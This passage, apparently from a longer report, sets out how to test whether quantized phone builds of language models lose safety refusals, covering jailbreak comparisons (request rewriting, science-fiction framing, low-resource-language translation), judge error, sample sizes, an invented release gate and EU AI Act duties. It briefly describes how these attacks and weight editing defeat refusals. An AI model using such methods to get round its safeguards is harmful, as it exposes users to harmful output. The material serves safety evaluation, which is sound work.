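The quantized build and the original must get the same number of attempts at each request. On Vicuna-7B, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack that rewrites the request beat one that hides it in science fiction by 32 points, but the rewriting attack could draw up to 25 replies and the fiction attack only one. When each could draw at most five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points, though the change also altered how that attack searched. Scoring a request by the worst of many replies also gives the judge more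 chances to err. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would flag at least one in a batch of 100 such replies about 63% of the time. The developer should therefore report both the share of replies that are harmful and the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply.

### The requests

Direct harmful requests come closest to what an ordinary person would type. The original model usually refuses nearly all of them, so even a small increase in compliance can be large in relative terms. Qwen2.5-3B fulfilled 1.6% of such requests before 4-bit quantization and 4.3% after, almost three times as many, yet a gate that tolerated a 5-point loss would have passed it. A 2-point margin makes more sense here, and it is practical to test because few labels change when nearly every answer is a firm refusal.

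Published jailbreak sets contain more borderline cases, which rounding is most likely to flip. They also represent people who copy a prompt from the internet without knowing how it works. But developers may have used these sets for safety training or for repairing the build, so some test prompts should be private. The test set should include subtle requests as well as blatant ones, since Agnihotri and colleagues found a larger shift on requests for deception than on SORRY-Bench.

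Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones test for over-refusal. Besides XSTest, the developer can use WildJailbreak's evaluation set, which has 210 harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The gate needs both sets, because 4-bit quantization made Llama-3.2-3B refuse more harmless requests only when they were written in that style.

The gate should cover every language the app supports. Al Hakim and colleagues' 4-bit builds gave fewer safe replies in Korean and Arabic even when English was unaffected, so an English test can't replace tests in other languages. The refusal tests in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* were only in English and did not include multi-turn attacks, in which a user works towards a harmful request over several messages.

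Multi-turn cases are hard to compare because the conversations diverge once the two builds reply differently. One solution is to replay the same saved conversation to both builds and compare only the final reply. This doesn't test how each build's own earlier replies would change the conversation, so a tester should also run a few live conversations.

The developer should set a separate limit for each kind of request. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single score for models on edge devices that balances accuracy, jailbreak resistance and privacy against energy, memory and response time. Such a score may help someone choose between models, but it is unsuitable as a gate because a build that lost refusals could still pass if it ran faster.

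### Judge error and human checks

A poor judge can invalidate an otherwise careful test, particularly in languages other than English. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and gave them to three models. A keyword search counted the attack as successful in 96.0% of cases, and a model judge in 2.7%. They reviewed 50 of Vicuna's final replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These replies contained no refusal phrase, but they didn't help with the request.

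No judge was always the strictest. For the science-fiction attack, the success rate was 0% according to a classifier trained on human preferences and 37.3% according to the model judge. A developer therefore can't make a test safe by picking the judge that reports the most harm on one set.

Judges can also shrink a real shift. Suppose a judge catches a share h of the truly harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of the others. If these shares are the same for both builds, then

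measured shift = (h − f) × true shift

In Kaya's test of Qwen2.5-3B with the opening supplied, the judge flagged 21.1% of replies as harmful, while 38.3% were harmful according to the human labels. The human labels agreed with 86% to 92% of the judge's flags. If the human labels are correct and we use the midpoint of 89%, the judge flags about 49% of harmful replies (h) and about 4% of harmless ones (f). A true loss of 5 points would then be measured as about 2.3, and a build with a measured loss just under 5 points could have lost about 11.

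The judge and the human labels differed on 27.9% of the replies that Kaya's length limit had cut off, compared with 12.9% of replies that ended naturally. A gate should therefore let replies run to the app's normal length. It can also use a simple, low-effort check from *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, which flags a build when the refusal rate measured by keyword search differs from the rate measured by a judge by 20 points or more.

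Two human labellers who don't know which build wrote which reply should still check every pair on which the judge's labels differ, plus a random sample of pairs on which they match. That sample should be larger than Kaya's 50. With 450 prompts, 18% churn and 100 matching pairs sampled, relabelling one reply in the sample would move the estimated shift by about 0.8 points. The labellers also have to be fluent in the language of the replies, which may be the hardest requirement for a small team to meet.

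### How many prompts

The sample size depends on churn and on the margin d, the largest loss that the developer is willing to accept. Score each prompt +1 if only the build fails, −1 if only the original fails, and 0 if they agree. Here a failure means fulfilling a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. The average score is the shift, and its standard error is

SE = √((churn − shift²) / n)

When the shift is close to zero, this is nearly √(churn / n). To rule out a loss of d at the one-sided 5% level, the estimated shift plus 1.645 standard errors must be below d. A build with no true shift passes 80% of the time if d is at least 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors. Rearranging gives

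n ≈ 6.18 × churn / d²

These are the approximate numbers of prompts for several combinations:

| Churn | 2-point margin | 3-point margin | 5-point margin | 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 460 | 210 | 75 | 20 |
| 10% | 1,550 | 690 | 250 | 60 |
| 18% | 2,780 | 1,240 | 445 | 110 |

(The smallest entries aren't reliable. At 3% churn, 75 prompts would include only about two changed labels, too few for the approximation to work.)

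Kaya found about 18% churn for two of the three 4-bit models with the opening supplied. At that rate, 50 prompts can rule out only losses above about 15 points. Sampling at the app's temperature needn't require many more prompts, since Kaya found similar churn at temperature 0.7.

An early run in the same study was misleading because its sample was too small. Kaya added the real rounding error to 16-bit Qwen2.5-3B, which should have reproduced the 4-bit build's behaviour. On 150 prompts, the altered model shifted by 0.7 points and the 4-bit build by 4.7, so the reproduction seemed to have failed. But the interval for the difference ran from −9.3 to +1.3, which includes zero. With all 562 prompts, the altered model reproduced most of the build's shift.

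The formula also assumes that the build has no true loss in refusal. If the true loss is 2 points and the margin is 5, only 3 points remain, and showing that the loss is acceptable takes about 1,240 prompts at 18% churn. A gate with 445 prompts will often give an inconclusive result for such a build.

Only distinct requests count towards n. Five replies to each of 90 prompts aren't equivalent to 450 prompts, because replies to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Near-duplicate requests cause the same problem. AdvBench has 520 requests, but Nguyen and colleagues used a standard subset of 50 to avoid repetition. SORRY-Bench contains several versions of each question, so Kaya calculated the intervals over its 120 questions rather than every prompt.

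### An invented build

Suppose a company wants to ship a 4-bit build of a 3-billion-parameter model in a phone assistant that supports English and Korean. For each set of prompts, it calculates a 90% interval (the estimated shift plus or minus 1.645 standard errors). The build passes a set if the whole interval is below the margin and fails if the whole interval is above it. If the interval includes the margin, the company investigates. The build has to pass every set.

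| Prompts | Number | Only the build failed | Only the original failed | Shift (points) | 90% interval | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests, English | 600 | 10 | 8 | +0.3 | −0.8 to +1.5 | 2 | Accept |
| Published jailbreaks, English | 450 | 52 | 31 | +4.7 | +1.4 to +8.0 | 5 | Investigate |
| Direct harmful requests, Korean | 450 | 58 | 20 | +8.4 | +5.3 to +11.6 | 5 | Reject |
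| Harmless lookalikes, English | 460 | 40 | 36 | +0.9 | −2.2 to +4.0 | 5 | Accept |
| Saved conversations, English | 120 | 11 | 10 | +0.8 | −5.4 to +7.1 | 10 | Accept |

The Korean result rules out this build for Korean speakers. If the 8-bit build shows no shift on the same prompts, the template and runtime are probably sound. The company can then try another 4-bit quantizer, ship the 8-bit file, or release without Korean support. A new 4-bit file has different rounding errors, so the company has to test it on all five sets, including those the old file passed.

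The jailbreak result is harder to interpret. The build has probably lost some refusals, but the loss could be 2 points or 7. The company should first have people check the labels, then run fresh prompts. Suppose that on 1,240 new prompts, the build alone fails 124 and the original alone fails 99. The build's failure rate is then 2.0 points higher. A second test gives a bad build another chance to pass by luck, so the company uses a wider 95% interval, which runs from −0.3 to +4.4. The build passes on jailbreaks because the whole interval is below 5. If the interval had still included 5, rejecting the build would have been the sensible default, since otherwise the company could keep testing until the build passed.

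Comparing a build with the original model only shows whether conversion made the model less safe. Llama-3.1-8B rarely gave safe replies in Korean even at 16 bits, so a build that matched it exactly would pass the comparison. The gate therefore also needs an absolute limit, such as fulfilling no more than 5% of direct harmful requests in any supported language. The limit should depend on the app, and be stricter for a children's assistant than for a coding tool.

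### Is it worth the cost?

The hypothetical test uses 2,080 prompts, so running it on the original model, the 8-bit build and the 4-bit build produces 6,240 replies. If a reply averages 300 tokens and a laptop generates 30 tokens a second, that takes about 17 hours. A phone that generates 10 tokens a second would take just as long to test the 4-bit build alone. Later tests can reuse the original's replies, so each further build adds about six hours on the laptop.

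Labelling costs more. Across the five sets, the judge labelled the two replies differently in 276 pairs. Two people would each read those pairs, plus up to 100 pairs from each set where the labels match. That is about 1,550 replies, or 26 hours per person at a minute per reply. A company can save money by running the riskiest set first. Here, the Korean prompts alone would have been enough to reject the build.

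This is still too much for someone who converts a model into two dozen formats for free. They could test the one or two most downloaded formats and mark the rest as untested. Even that would be more informative than attaching the original model's safety documentation to every file.

False alarms are another drawback. At 80% power, the gate fails to accept an unchanged build on one set in five, so the build would pass five independent sets on the first try only 33% of the time. Raising the chance of passing all five to 80% takes nearly twice as many prompts, about 810 per set at 18% churn and a 5-point margin. But most of these false alarms lead to more testing rather than a discarded build. The gate would reject an unchanged build outright only if the estimated shift were more than four standard errors from the true value, which happens less than once in 10,000 tests.

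A set of 450 jailbreak prompts is excessive for apps that don't take open-ended requests, such as a phone keyboard that only suggests the next word or a button that turns bullet points into a polite email. Over-refusal may be the bigger problem for these apps. A summariser, for example, needs to be able to summarise a news story about a murder. But it also reads emails and web pages written by strangers, which can contain instructions aimed at the model. A small test with the app's real inputs, including some hostile ones, would suit these apps better than the full gate.

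An external filter can make the build's own refusals less important. If a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests, and the requests it misses are no more likely to get past the model than the ones it blocks, an 8-point drop in the build's refusal rate becomes a 0.8-point drop in the app's. But the two layers may fail on the same requests, since a prompt disguised well enough to fool the filter may also be one the model only just refuses. The company should therefore test the whole app with the filter on. If it publishes the model file, it should also test the build alone, because other people may use it without the filter.

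The most serious objection to a gate is that anyone who holds the weights can remove refusal altogether. Kaya makes this point about supplied openings, arguing that they aren't a realistic attack on a model whose owner can undo its safety training directly. A gate is close to useless against a determined attacker with technical skill and access to the weights, and nobody should present a passing result as protection against one.

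Most users, however, will never edit a weight file. A teenager who asks a phone assistant about self-harm, or an angry person who asks how to hurt a neighbour, will see whatever the shipped build produces. So will someone who pastes in a jailbreak from a forum or presses "regenerate" until the answer changes. Refusal still affects what these people see, and if conversion weakens it, all of them are affected at once without anyone having chosen it. The gate is meant to protect them, so its main tests should let the model write the opening of its reply. Supplying the opening is a useful stress test, but the result shouldn't decide a release unless the app lets users edit the model's replies.

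### Who is responsible?

In the EU, the answer depends on who made the build. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it generates language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations. This test is only indicative, but the threshold is roughly the compute used to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data, so many models that run on phones meet it.

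The European Commission lists quantization among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. It therefore counts everything a provider does to its own model after pre-training as part of the same model, so a developer's own 4-bit build is not a new model. The developer must keep the model's technical documentation up to date, including the testing process and evaluation results. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice similarly promise to update their documentation for new versions of the same model (quoted in Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs*, 2025).

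A developer who knows that a 4-bit build refuses less often than the published figures suggest would find it hard to meet those duties without disclosing it. But having to document evaluations doesn't oblige a developer to measure refusal in every build. Providers of free and open-source models are also exempt from this documentation unless their models pose a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

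Third parties who convert a model have even fewer duties. The European Commission considers them providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the change must use more than a third of the original model's training compute. Post-training quantization uses far less. Running 128 calibration samples of 2,048 tokens through a 3-billion-weight model takes about 1.6 × 10^15 operations, counting two per weight for each token. For a model trained with 10^23 operations, the one-third threshold is about 20 million times higher.

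Compute is a poor guide to changes in refusal, because a conversion that halved a model's refusal rate would be just as far below the threshold as one that changed nothing. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that, under a later FAQ from the Commission's AI Office, duties can also depend on who has operational control of the resulting system. That could matter for an app maker who converts a model and runs it in a product, but it probably wouldn't apply to someone who only uploads a file.

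The Act requires model evaluations with adversarial testing only for models that pose a systemic risk. It presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, 100 times the general-purpose threshold, so a typical phone model isn't covered. The safety chapter of the code of practice applies only to the same group of models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* gives OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus as examples of models the chapter was written for.

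Even for those models, the code allows signatories to skip independent external evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, describes comparable benchmark performance as part of that judgment. If a company applied this exemption to quantized versions and the benchmarks measured only general ability, a 4-bit version could qualify while refusing quite different requests than the original model does.

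App makers have their own duties, because a company that builds a model into a product may be the provider of the resulting *AI system*. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), since 2 August 2026 new chatbots have had to tell users that they are talking to an AI. The rules for high-risk uses such as education and employment start on 2 December 2027. Under draft guidance, an app presented as suitable for almost anything could count as high-risk unless its maker rules out high-risk uses.

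The closest thing to a legal duty to refuse is a new ban on AI systems that create sexual images, video or audio of children, or of identifiable people without their consent. As Mayer Brown explains, the ban also applies to a company that puts a system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such output, and companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. It doesn't apply to text chat, but the maker of a quantized image generator would be unwise to rely on safety tests of the 16-bit version.

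The European Commission's examples of providers don't include runtime makers. When someone uploads a model to an online repository, the provider is the uploader, not the repository's host. But a runtime often supplies the default temperature and chat template, and sometimes the quantizer, so a single update from its maker can change how thousands of builds behave.

Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 requires no test of a modified copy, but an app maker that buys a converted model from a supplier can ask for more in its contract, including the checksum, the test settings and the results for each set of prompts. A grade from a public safety benchmark such as AILuminate, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, is useful only if it comes from testing the build in question.

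A workable division of labour would follow what each party controls:

| Party | What it controls | EU duties for a typical phone model | What it could reasonably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Original and official builds | Documentation, unless exempt as open-source | Test official builds and publish the original's results for each prompt |
| Converter | Quantizer, calibration text and file | Usually none as a model provider | Test the most popular formats and mark the others as untested |
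| Runtime maker | Default template, sampling and arithmetic | None in the Commission's examples | Keep defaults stable and announce changes that affect replies |
| App maker | Final file, system prompt, filter and languages | Duties for AI systems, depending on the use | Run the full gate before release and after every change |

The app maker is the only party that sees the final combination, so it is best placed to run the last test. That test takes much less work if the developer has published the original model's replies or labels.

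Enforcement has just begun. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's guidelines do not cover other EU law, including liability law. If a build's reply contributed to someone's injury, an app maker that never tested the build could still have to defend that decision in court.
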